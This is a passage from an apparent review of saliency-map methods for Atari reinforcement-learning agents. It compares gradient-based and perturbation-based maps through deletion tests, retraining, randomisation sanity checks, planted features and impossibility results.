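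Rosynski and colleagues preferred guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU. In Seaquest, it marked the oxygen bar and the divers already collected, while Grad-CAM marked neither. In Breakout, it marked the place at the top of the wall where the ball was about to break through, which Grad-CAM also did not mark. Plain gradients were so noisy that the researchers considered them poorly suited to finding faults in agents.

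Resolution alone did not explain the differences. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, but Rosynski and colleagues mostly applied it to the first, which has a finer grid, because the maps looked better there. Grad-CAM did have one advantage early in training, showing recognisable objects sooner than guided backpropagation did. A reviewer who compared only one gradient method with one perturbation method on these agents could easily have attributed a quirk of Grad-CAM to all gradient methods.

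### Two sets of important regions in Breakout

In the master's thesis *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Helmboldt (2022) reports that perturbation-based and gradient-based methods mark different input regions for the same policy. The thesis uses two agents trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation of Q-values. Both agents have the same network architecture and take the last four grey frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, as input. The stronger agent scored 380 points and the weaker one 38. Their training differed only in that the stronger agent received a signal when it lost a life.

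Helmboldt computed eight kinds of map for the Q-value of the action each agent preferred. Five came from methods the thesis counts as gradient-based: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by a gradient map) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The other three came from perturbation methods: RISE with 8,000 masks, and LIME with the frame divided into segments by either Quickshift or Felzenszwalb.

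Helmboldt used a deletion test to see whether the marked pixels mattered. At each step of the game, the program computed the map on the intact frames, blacked out a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, and let the agent choose its move from the altered frames. The agent played one full game for each method and share, up to 10% of the pixels. The table gives the share at which the reward first fell to 5% of its original level.

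| Method | What it mainly deleted | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Ball in some frames, a few pixels of the lower bricks | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| SmoothGrad | Mostly empty space below the bricks | Not reached | Not reached |
| Grad-CAM | Strip at the top edge (weaker agent), large patches near ball and paddle (stronger agent) | Not reached | 2.7% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Clusters of pixels, sometimes on the ball or paddle | 1.6% | 2.4% |
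| LRP | Ball and part of the paddle | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| LIME, Quickshift | Upper right bricks (weaker agent), a row of middle bricks (stronger agent) | Not reached | 1.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | Stripes across the upper and middle bricks | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| RISE | A patch of bricks on the right | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Helmboldt concludes that the gradient-based methods mark the ball, the paddle and the lower bricks, that the perturbation methods mark the upper right bricks, and that both are correct. The clearest contrast is between LRP, which marked the ball and part of the paddle for deletion, and RISE, which marked only bricks. A person could play without those bricks, but the agents still lost nearly all their reward when the bricks were deleted.

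The difference between perturbation-based and gradient-based maps is less clear than this summary suggests. SmoothGrad marked mostly empty background for both agents, and Grad-CAM marked a useless strip for the weaker agent. LRP, which gives the sharpest contrast with RISE, is not a gradient method under the stricter classifications. Without LRP, the evidence for a difference comes mainly from the plain gradient, which marked some bricks as well as the ball.

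The thesis also doesn't report how much the maps overlap. For the stronger agent, 0.5% of the frame is about 35 pixels and 1.4% is about 99. Two random sets of those sizes would share no pixels about 61% of the time, so an empty intersection on one frame would be weak evidence of a difference. However, LRP repeatedly marked the ball and RISE repeatedly marked bricks, which suggests a real difference.

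The rewards are noisy because each point on the deletion curves comes from a single game. For the weaker agent, some deletions of irrelevant background coincided with twice the normal reward. Dips below the 5% threshold may also be accidental. Guided Grad-CAM reached the threshold at 1.6% for the weaker agent, but most later points were above it again.

It is also unclear why deleting bricks makes the agent play worse. The background in Breakout is black, so a deleted brick looks like one that the ball has already knocked out. The agent has seen many walls with missing bricks, but probably few with a gap in the middle rows and every brick below it intact. It may rely on the deleted bricks as landmarks, as Helmboldt suggests, or it may play badly whenever the wall looks unfamiliar. Deleting randomly chosen patches of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but the thesis doesn't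 report such a test.

### How patch size alone could separate the families

Perturbation-based and gradient-based maps could mark different regions in Breakout even if the network were linear, because RISE hides many neighboring pixels at once, whereas a gradient is computed for each pixel separately. Helmboldt's masks consist of blocks about nine pixels wide, while the ball covers only a few pixels.

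Suppose the Q-value has a derivative of 0.15 with respect to each of the ball's four pixels and 0.02 with respect to each brick pixel, and all these pixels have a brightness of 0.5. The gradient ranks the ball's pixels far above the brick pixels. Hiding the ball lowers the Q-value by 4 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.3, but hiding a block of 81 brick pixels lowers it by 81 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.81, so a method that hides whole blocks ranks the bricks first.

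Both rankings would be correct, because a single ball pixel would matter more than a single brick pixel, but a large piece of the wall would matter more than the ball. Nobody has shown that this happened in Helmboldt's agents. A researcher could check by multiplying each gradient by the pixel's brightness, adding up the products over the blocks that RISE hides, and seeing whether the bricks then rank first. If they do, patch size explains the disagreement; otherwise, saturation or another nonlinear effect probably contributes.

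### State value and action value

The regions marked on a policy's saliency map also depend on which output the map explains. Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions most salient to the actor were generally very different from those most salient to the critic. In Breakout, the actor's blur map came to mark the ball and paddle as training progressed. The critic's map marked the upper left corner, where the agent was digging a tunnel through the bricks. A ball that gets through the tunnel bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall and earns many points.

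Rosynski and colleagues found a similar division with guided backpropagation. Their Breakout agent had separate value and advantage streams, like Wang and colleagues' Enduro agent. The value map was stronger where the ball would break through the wall, and the advantage map was slightly stronger on the agent's own paddle. A perturbation method and a gradient method therefore gave similar results on different agents once the researchers separated the value of a state from the choice of an action.

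Huber and colleagues tested this distinction more systematically, but only for perturbation methods. They trained DQN agents on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and applied occlusion, the blur method, RISE, LIME and SARFA to 1,000 states from each game. To score a map, they started from a fully altered frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the map was good, the output would rise quickly.

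They measured two outputs. For the value of the state, they used the Q-value q(s, a) of the action under study, divided by its value on the original frame. For the choice of action, they estimated the advantage by subtracting the average Q-value over all actions:

$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} q(s,b)$$

Here n is the number of actions. Suppose the Q-values for three actions are 15.04, 15.00 and 14.96. Hiding the displayed score lowers each by 3, but the best action's advantage is still 0.04 and the agent makes the same move. Hiding a ghost instead changes the Q-values to 15.00, 15.04 and 14.96. The original action's Q-value falls by only 0.04, but its advantage drops to zero and the agent switches to the second action. An occlusion map of the Q-value would rate the displayed score 75 times as high as the ghost, although only hiding the ghost changes the agent's move.

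In the experiments, occlusion generally did best for the state value and SARFA for the advantage, although LIME did better on most measures in Breakout. In the Pac-Man states that Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA never marked the displayed score, while the other four methods often did. The score is a good sign of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

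The results also depended on what replaced the hidden pixels. Occlusion and SARFA maps made with black patches did well when the test also covered pixels with black, but very poorly when it used random noise. When Huber and colleagues switched to grey patches for occlusion and blur for SARFA, both methods did better on the noise test but fell to about the level of random maps on the black test. No method did well on every version of the test. RISE came closest, but it did considerably worse than occlusion or SARFA with settings suited to the test.

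Helmboldt's maps all explain a Q-value, so they reflect both the state's value and the choice of action. This may be one reason the perturbation maps favoured bricks, which determine how many points remain to be won. It can't fully explain the difference between the families, because the gradient-based maps used the same Q-value. Running both families on the advantage would show whether they agree more closely on the choice of move.

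### Adding up saliency by object

Unlike Helmboldt, Beylier and colleagues studied how much of an agent's saliency falls on each object and how this changes during training. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, learn Q-values from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The other two, A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly and use only recent experience. All the agents had the same convolutional layers.

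For each game, the researchers used a fixed set of 50 inputs in which every object was visible and no two objects overlapped. In Breakout, the objects were the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score. For the gradient and blur methods, the saliency of an object o is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{x}\ \sum_{p \in o} S_p(x)$$

where S_p(x) is the normalised absolute saliency of pixel p on input x. The LRP version adds up relevance in a similar way. Because the inputs stay the same throughout training, any change in h comes from the network's weights.

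Early in training, saliency for all four algorithms moved away from the bricks and the score and towards the ball and paddle, before the rewards improved much. It then moved back to the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN but not for A2C and PPO, which produced the split of about 60% to 20% mentioned earlier. Skill alone doesn't explain this split, since QR-DQN scored about 400 points, like A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200.

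Recolouring the bricks, as described earlier, ruined the play of DQN and QR-DQN but not that of A2C and PPO. Changing a similar number of pixels in the displayed score and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any algorithm. The bricks must therefore matter to DQN and QR-DQN in some way, since these agents don't fail after just any unfamiliar change to the screen. The test doesn't show whether they use the bricks' colour, outline or arrangement.

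Beylier and colleagues traced part of the agents' reliance on the bricks to the size of the replay buffer. The bricks' share of the saliency was about 60% with buffers of 100,000 or a million experiences, compared with about 25% with small buffers. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each result is an average over only three agents. Still, changing the buffer size shifted both the saliency and the agents' fragility in the expected direction, which is better evidence of reliance than a saliency map alone.

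This account is also relevant to Helmboldt's agents, which had learned from a buffer of a million experiences. By this account, such agents would probably depend on bricks, so the damage from deleting the patches that RISE marked is less surprising.

### Replication with four methods

Beylier and colleagues repeated several of their LRP results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method. All four methods showed the reliance on bricks and differences in saliency profiles between algorithms. They also gave a similar picture of the general course of training.

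The four methods also agreed in a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball affected the reward, while in another the agent also earned points for hitting the second. The researchers trained 50 agents on each variant. All four methods gave more saliency to the first ball in the first variant and to the second ball in the second. When agents could go after only one ball at a time, they mostly chose the ball that had received more saliency.

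This is good evidence that the two families can mark the same object as important, but the maps explain the last hidden layer, a set of 512 units just before the output, rather than the policy's chosen action directly. Of the four versions, only LRP weights each unit by its contribution to the output. A unit that barely affects the action can therefore influence the gradient and blur maps as much as one that determines it.

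Beylier and colleagues also describe training five agents per algorithm and game for each saliency method in the Atari replication. If each method had its own agents, the agreement between the methods' maps shows that agents trained with the same algorithm tend to rely on the same objects, but not that two maps of one agent match on a given frame.

The four methods differed in several ways:

- **Background:** In the custom Pong games, gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method all put more than 60% of their saliency outside the objects. LRP put more on the objects than any of them.
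- **Bricks:** For A2C and PPO agents in Breakout, SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share than the other methods did, which made these agents look more like the DQN agents.
- **Displayed score:** In custom Pong, LRP gave the agent's score much less saliency than the other three methods did.

A large share of saliency on the background doesn't necessarily mean that the agent uses the background, because the wide blur mask gives small objects a halo of high scores. Suppose that only the ball matters, that it is almost a point, and that the network's units respond in proportion to the strength of the blur at the ball. Then only about 15% of the ball's saliency falls within two pixels of its centre, and the rest lies further out.

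Beylier and colleagues suggest that saliency similarly spills from the paddle onto the displayed score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. They also suggest that SmoothGrad highlights the bricks because saliency from the ball or score spreads into the wall and averaging amplifies it. If they're right, these differences come from the methods' resolution and not from what the agent uses, but they didn't test either explanation.

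One LRP result held only weakly with gradient maps. In a simulated task, an agent controlled the muscles of an arm to press coloured buttons. LRP assigned the buttons more saliency in agents trained with moving buttons than in agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009). Gradient maps differed in the same direction on average, but the statistical test was inconclusive. Training took several days, so the researchers didn't repeat this experiment with SmoothGrad or the blur method.

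### Different pixels, same object

Two maps with no top pixels in common can still indicate the same object, as in the earlier example of a ball's edge and a patch beside it. Maps with the same top pixels can also differ on which object matters more. Suppose both maps mark the same 12 pixels, four on the ball and eight on the paddle, so their top-12 overlap is 1. In one map, each ball pixel scores 10 and each paddle pixel scores 1, so the ball gets 83% of the total. In the other, each ball pixel scores 1 and each paddle pixel scores 2, so the ball gets 20%.

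Averaging over frames can hide further disagreement. If one map marks the ball on odd frames and the paddle on even frames, and the other does the opposite, they disagree on every frame but have the same average profile. A reviewer can therefore use an average over 50 frames to see what the agent generally relies on, but not to check whether two methods agree about a particular move.

The distinction between pixels and objects helps to reconcile the Breakout studies. Helmboldt's LRP maps of DQN-type agents ranked the ball's pixels highest, whereas Beylier and colleagues found that LRP put about 60% of the saliency on the bricks. Both can be true of the same map. Suppose the ball has eight pixels with a score of 3 each, the paddle has 16 with a score of 1, and the wall has 400 with a score of 0.15. The ball has the eight brightest pixels but only 24% of the total, while the bricks have 60%.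 (The two studies also used different versions of LRP, so this is only part of the explanation.)

Sums over objects favour large objects for the same reason. A map of random noise would put more saliency on the wall than on the ball because the wall has more pixels. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in custom Pong, the ball's share of the saliency rose even in networks that had not yet learned anything. The comparison between algorithms is more informative than the 60% itself, because the wall was the same size for all four and its size alone can't explain why its share was three times as large for DQN as for PPO.

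Whether two maps agree also depends on how finely a researcher divides the objects. Helmboldt's plain gradients marked some of the lower bricks and RISE marked bricks further up. Beylier and colleagues would count all of these as "bricks", but a researcher who treats each row as an object would say the maps marked different objects. Treating the wall as one object is reasonable if a reviewer wants to know whether new colours will break the policy, but not if the reviewer wants to know where the agent is digging its tunnel.

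## How can one tell which map is right?

A gradient map and a perturbation map of the same output can both be correct, because they measure different things. Either can still mislead a reviewer about what the network relies on. Researchers have no ground truth for this in a trained network, so they check maps indirectly by deleting what a map marks, randomising the network, planting a feature whose importance they already know, or changing the game the agent is playing. These checks can expose bad maps, but few of them help a reviewer choose between gradient and perturbation methods.

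### Deletion tests

In a deletion test, a researcher removes parts of the input in order of saliency, highest first, and records the output after each step. A map scores better if the output falls faster. Researchers usually summarise the result as the area under the curve of output against the amount of input removed. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, also describe the reverse order, in which the lowest-ranked parts are removed first and the output should stay high for as long as possible.

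The order of deletion matters when inputs are redundant. If f = min(1, a + b) and a = b = 1, a map that marks only a is reasonable, since a alone is enough to produce the output. Deleting a first leaves the output at 1, so the map looks bad. The reverse test deletes the unmarked input b first, which also leaves the output at 1, but in this test an unchanged output makes the map look good. Schwenke and Atzmueller use the reverse order for this reason.

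Occlusion has a built-in advantage in the usual version of the test. It scores each part by how much the output drops when that part alone is removed, and the first step of the test measures the same drop. If the map and the test use the same patches and the same fill, no other map can beat occlusion on that step.

This advantage can outweigh a better ranking. In the earlier example f = max(a, b) + 0.5c, with a = 1, b = 0.9 and c = 1, the output is 1.5. Occlusion ranks c first, then a, then b, and deleting the inputs in that order lowers the output to 1.0, 0.9 and 0. The gradient ranks a first, then c, then b, and deleting in that order lowers the output to 1.4, 0.9 and 0. Occlusion scores better because its first deletion lowers the output more, even though a and b together supply twice as much of the output as c.

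Off-distribution inputs may also help perturbation methods in the deletion test, because the network may react to the holes that the test leaves in the input. A perturbation method computes its scores from frames with similar holes, so its ranking already includes that reaction, which the test then counts as importance. A gradient taken at the intact frame does not include the reaction. This would help explain why the occlusion maps of Huber and colleagues did well or badly depending on what the test used to fill the holes.

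The advantage doesn't always decide the outcome. In Helmboldt's deletion test on Breakout agents, layer-wise relevance propagation beat every perturbation method. But that test couldn't show whether the ball or the bricks mattered more, because deleting either one ruined the agents' play.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the off-distribution problem. A researcher computes a map for every training image, removes the highest-ranked share of each image, and trains a new network on what is left. Images with parts missing are no longer off-distribution for the new network, because it was trained on them. If it is much less accurate than the original, the removed parts contained information that the task requires.

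However, ROAR tests a new network, not the one the reviewer asked about. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their faces, and a map correctly marks the faces. A new network trained on photographs with the faces removed may learn to recognise dogs by their legs and do almost as well, and the map then gets a bad score. ROAR measures what information remains in the data, which may not show what the original network used. The problem is worse for a policy, because a retrained agent may adopt another strategy and reach different states of the game.

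The shape of the holes can also reveal the correct label. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a handwritten 3, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a 3, and the new network can recognize the digit from the hole. Accuracy then stays high, which makes the map look bad because it was precise. This may put finely detailed gradient maps at a disadvantage against perturbation maps that mark a coarse block.

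Schwenke and Atzmueller measured such leakage on small artificial tasks where they knew exactly what the remaining inputs implied. They compared each retrained network's accuracy with the accuracy achievable by applying the task's logic to the visible inputs and making the most likely guess about the rest. The gap, averaged over tasks, was between 4 and 21 percentage points, depending on the saliency method. In the more complex tasks, guessing could not explain the retrained networks' accuracy.

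Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since each method needs its own networks for each share of the input removed. Schwenke and Atzmueller trained more than 400,000 networks, which was possible only because the networks and datasets were tiny.

### Randomisation tests

A map should change when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new maps with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

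The tests covered a large photograph classifier and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

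*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), a later study along the same lines, found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified in the backward pass responded to random weights.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high, and people could still make out the bird in a map from a network with many randomised layers. This happens because both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so if the input is a digit on a black background, even a random gradient produces a map in the shape of the digit.

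These results matter for policies because researchers have often chosen methods by eye. Rosynski and colleagues preferred guided backpropagation for their Atari agents, partly because plain gradients looked noisy. But guided backpropagation failed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, which plain gradients passed.

The study can't settle the choice between the two families, because it included no perturbation methods. Occlusion would probably pass a numerical version of the test, since its scores come directly from the outputs, which change when the weights do. But its maps could still look plausible for an untrained network. The blur score, for instance, is zero in any uniform area whatever the weights are, so on a Pong frame even an untrained agent's blur map can mark only the surroundings of the ball, the paddles and other visible objects. A blur map that marks objects in Pong is therefore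 no evidence that the agent has learned anything, and only differences between the objects' scores can provide such evidence.

#### Does failing the test condemn a method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the tasks used in the sanity checks distorted the results. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network marks the digit, and a map of a random network may mark it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method depends on the network's weights. Photographs with one centred object may have the same problem.

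They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something conspicuous. In one task, some images showed a digit with an added shape, and one network had to name the digit while another had to identify the shape. In another task, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now marked the relevant object for the trained network, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, as did the maps from plain gradients.

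This refutes the strongest reading of the original result, that guided backpropagation ignores the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that a failed test shows only that the network's architecture is enough to produce plausible maps for that combination of method and task. But Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mainly of example maps, and it doesn't show that the method is safe to use on an ordinary task. Whether the cause is the method or the task, a reviewer who can't tell a trained network's map from a random network's has learned nothing about the training. The practical solution is for reviewers to run the test on their own network and inputs.

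#### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this concern to interpretability research as a whole. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately omitted the correction for running many statistical tests at once. The paper collects similar cases in AI, where researchers ran a method on a randomly initialised network and still got a plausible explanation. Its example for saliency maps is the work of Adebayo and colleagues.

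Its own experiments concern probes, simple classifiers trained to read a label from a network's internal activity. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. The comparison with chance was therefore misleading.

The paper proposes a general version of this comparison. A researcher chooses a measure of how good an explanation is, computes it for the trained network and for B randomised networks, and calculates

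$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. For saliency maps, the suggested measure is the correlation between the maps' scores and the actual effects of interventions.

Under that measure, an occlusion map can fail even though it records exactly what covering each patch does. If the intervention is covering the same patches, the map correlates perfectly with the intervention's effects in the trained network and in every random one. Every random network then scores at least as high as the trained one, so p̂ is 1. A gradient map could pass if the trained network happened to be closer to linear than the random ones. The comparison with random networks can show whether a pattern comes from training, but not which of two maps describes the trained network more accurately.

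### Planted features

Another approach is to build a case with a known answer, as in the hint-pixel experiment described at the start. In that experiment, blur maps revealed a difference between agents that played alike and helped students pick the more robust one. Greydanus and colleagues asked the 31 students what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the agent that had real hints, 67.7% named the ball after watching plain video, and the same percentage named the hint pixels after watching video with maps. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the change could come from a second viewing, but many explained in their own words that the highlighted dots had changed their minds.

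The experiment is good evidence that blur maps can reveal a shortcut. It doesn't show whether they do so better than gradient maps, because the researchers tested only the blur method. A gradient map might have marked the hint pixels just as clearly, or made them hard to pick out among other bright pixels. Beylier and colleagues came closer to a comparison with their two-ball Pong games, in which maps from both families highlighted the expected ball more than the other one.

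Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network uses only that feature. In some frames, the maps for agents with real hints showed high saliency on both the hints and the ball, but they alone can't show whether the agents used the ball. A reviewer could find out by scrambling the hints during play and recording how far the reward falls.

#### Logical gates as an answer key

Schwenke and Atzmueller used logic to make it more certain which inputs a map should mark. Their networks received a short list of numbers and had to compute a formula built from AND, OR and XOR gates (XOR here means that exactly one input is positive). Some of the numbers had no effect on the answer. If a network is right on every possible list, the formula determines which numbers it needs. For example, when both inputs to a gate are positive, the network needs both to compute "true" for an AND gate, but either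 one is enough for an OR gate.

They tested 14 saliency methods on 21 such datasets. A method failed on an input list if it scored a needed number no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant one. To be generous, they treated negative scores in whichever way gave each method the fewest failures. The table shows some of the results for networks with perfect test accuracy.

| Method | Family | Input lists with a failure |
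|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 25% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Gradient | 27% |
| Feature permutation | Perturbation | 32% |
| KernelSHAP | Perturbation | 40% |
| SHAP-IQ (estimates interactions as well) | Perturbation | 45% |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient | 49% |
| GradCAM++ | Gradient | 53% |

No method consistently captured all the needed information, and even integrated gradients, the best on this measure, failed on a quarter of the lists. The best and worst methods were both gradient-based, so knowing a method's family would not have helped a reviewer choose. Every method had difficulty with XOR gates. The effect of one XOR input depends entirely on the others, and a single score per input can't represent that.

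The standard is demanding, since one misplaced number makes the whole list a failure. The answer key applies to the network's final decision, whereas many saliency methods explain its raw output. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that an irrelevant number can slightly shift the raw output of a network that always decides correctly. Some of the "errors" may therefore be accurate reports of these shifts, but they would still mislead a reviewer who wants to know what a decision depends on. It is uncertain how far the failure rates carry over to images, because the lists had no neighbouring pixels, objects or background.

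### Changing the game

All the pixel-level tests have the weakness that a blurred or blacked-out frame may be one the game could never produce. Atrey, Clary and Jensen, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, avoided this by changing the game's state instead of the pixels and letting the game draw the frame. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object.

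They began with the 46 published claims about agents from their survey. Of these, 21 were based on gradient maps, 11 on perturbation maps such as blur, 5 on object maps, which hide whole objects, and 9 on attention. Only 3 of the claims were tested more directly, and none of those 3 was based on gradient maps. One of the tests only collected more maps from further games, while the other two changed what was on the screen.

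Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own on agents trained with the algorithm A2C, using gradient, blur and object maps.

In Breakout, an agent's blur map was bright around a gap, or tunnel, in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers shifted the wall sideways or mirrored it, with and without the ball and paddle. The bright region did not follow the tunnel consistently. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right.

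In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward to different degrees, so the maps correctly marked the score as important. But the score's saliency over time stayed much the same whichever change they made, so a reviewer watching only the maps could not have told a harmless change from a damaging one.

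This experiment also compares the two families against the same intervention, which is rare. The researchers correlated the change in the score's saliency with the change in reward. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.29 for gradient maps in the three conditions reported, and −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps. Gradient maps did better, but even a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

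In ordinary play of Amidar, the blur maps showed a weak link between saliency and distance from the player for all five enemies, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. Closer enemies were more salient, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. But the link probably came from something else that changed along with distance, because the correlations scattered around zero when the researchers moved the enemies. In the gradient maps, moving an enemy had no effect on its saliency.

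These results count against people's interpretations of the maps more than against the maps themselves. An agent may have memorised one tunnel in one place, in which case a map that dims when the tunnel moves would be correct. In the enemy experiment, the researchers measured how saliency changed with distance, but not whether the agent dodged. Testing that requires moving an enemy and recording the agent's actions.

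Interventions that measure behaviour directly can settle more. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks in Breakout, the fall in reward showed what the agents depended on without using a map. But such tests can put the agent in a state it has never met, even if the game can draw that state, and they can change more than the researcher intended. Moving the player, for instance, changes its distance from every enemy.

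### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some researchers doubt that any test could identify a generally reliable map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) provides the main theoretical support for this doubt. Its theorem concerns a user who knows only a feature's saliency score and wants to infer how the output changes when that feature changes slightly from its present value, such as whether raising the feature raises the output, or whether the output responds to it at all.

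The theorem applies to methods that are both complete (the scores add up to the output minus its baseline value) and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that

- the feature can vary continuously around its present value
- the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about
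- the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

Under these assumptions, any rule for answering the user's question from the score satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting its absence. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the rule is no better than guessing.

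Two models with one feature show why. Let the feature t be 1 and its baseline 0. The first model is f(t) = t. The second rises from 0 to 1.2 as t goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at t = 1. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. But a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score measures the total change in output from the baseline, so it can't show whether the output is rising or falling at t = 1.

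The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, one from each family. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, single-patch occlusion or the blur score, because they aren't complete. Some summaries are broader than the proof. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, for example, describes the result as if it applied to every attribution method. In the example above, the plain gradient is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, but it can fail for larger ones.

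A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem arises in networks that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether saliency methods could predict the effect of changing a single feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all five methods were close to guessing on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, so a map could be useless for this test and still identify the right object.

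After reporting their negative result, Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing directly whether a feature affects the output. A user tries random values of the feature and checks whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount. This test never flags a feature that has no effect. If the model's slope has a known upper limit, the user can calculate how many tries are enough to make detecting a real effect likely. With a slope of at most 1, five tries give a better than 90% chance of detecting a feature that can move the output by 0.01 when it changes by up to 0.05.

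The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features vary independently. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, the same guarantee takes about 20,000 runs of the network, roughly as many as it takes to make 78 blur maps of a Pong frame. For 20 pixels, it takes about 200 million. A reviewer can often avoid this by testing a whole object at once. For example, changing the brightness of all the ball's pixels together brings the number back down to five.

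## Does combining the two families give a fuller picture?

If gradient-based and perturbation-based maps each find some regions that the other misses, a reviewer who uses both should miss fewer regions. But the reviewer also gets false alarms from both maps, and the benefit shrinks when the two methods make the same mistakes.

Suppose a set of frames contains 1,000 regions, and the network relies on 100 of them. Each map marks 70 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. If the two maps err independently, both miss about 9 of the 100, so their union, meaning every region that at least one map marks, contains the other 91 but also about 88 false alarms. Their intersection has only about 2 false alarms but contains only about 49 of the 100.

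In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, both families can miss redundant inputs and mark a conspicuous object that the network ignores. Suppose both maps miss the same 20 redundant regions and share 30 of their 45 false alarms, with their other errors independent. The combinations are then less accurate than before, even though each map's own accuracy is unchanged.

| | Relevant regions marked | False alarms | Share of marked regions that matter |
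|---|---|---|---|
| One map | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| Union, independent errors | 91 | 88 | 51% |
| Union, shared errors | 79 | 60 | 57% |
| Intersection, independent errors | 49 | 2 | 96% |
| Intersection, shared errors | 61 | 30 | 67% |

With shared errors, adding the second map reduces missed regions from 30 to 21, rather than to 9. The intersection also becomes much less trustworthy, even though the overlap between the maps rises from 0.45 to 0.80, so higher overlap is not a sign of reliability here. To find the redundant regions, a reviewer needs a method that doesn't share the blind spot, such as hiding two regions at once.

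The union also marks more of the frame than either map does. If two top-5% sets have an overlap of 0.2, their union covers 9% of the frame. The reviewer should therefore compare the union with the top 9% of a single map, which may reveal just as much.

### Averages and maxima

Researchers usually combine the scores rather than the top-k sets. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, then take the average, maximum or product at each pixel. The maximum works like a union and the product like an intersection. A pixel that scores 1 in one map and 0 in the other averages 0.5, as does a pixel that scores 0.5 in both, so a viewer can't tell from the average whether the maps agree.

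Rescaling can also make one map dominate the average. If one pixel in the gradient map is ten times as bright as any other, dividing by the maximum leaves every other pixel at 0.1 or less. The average then looks much like the perturbation map alone.

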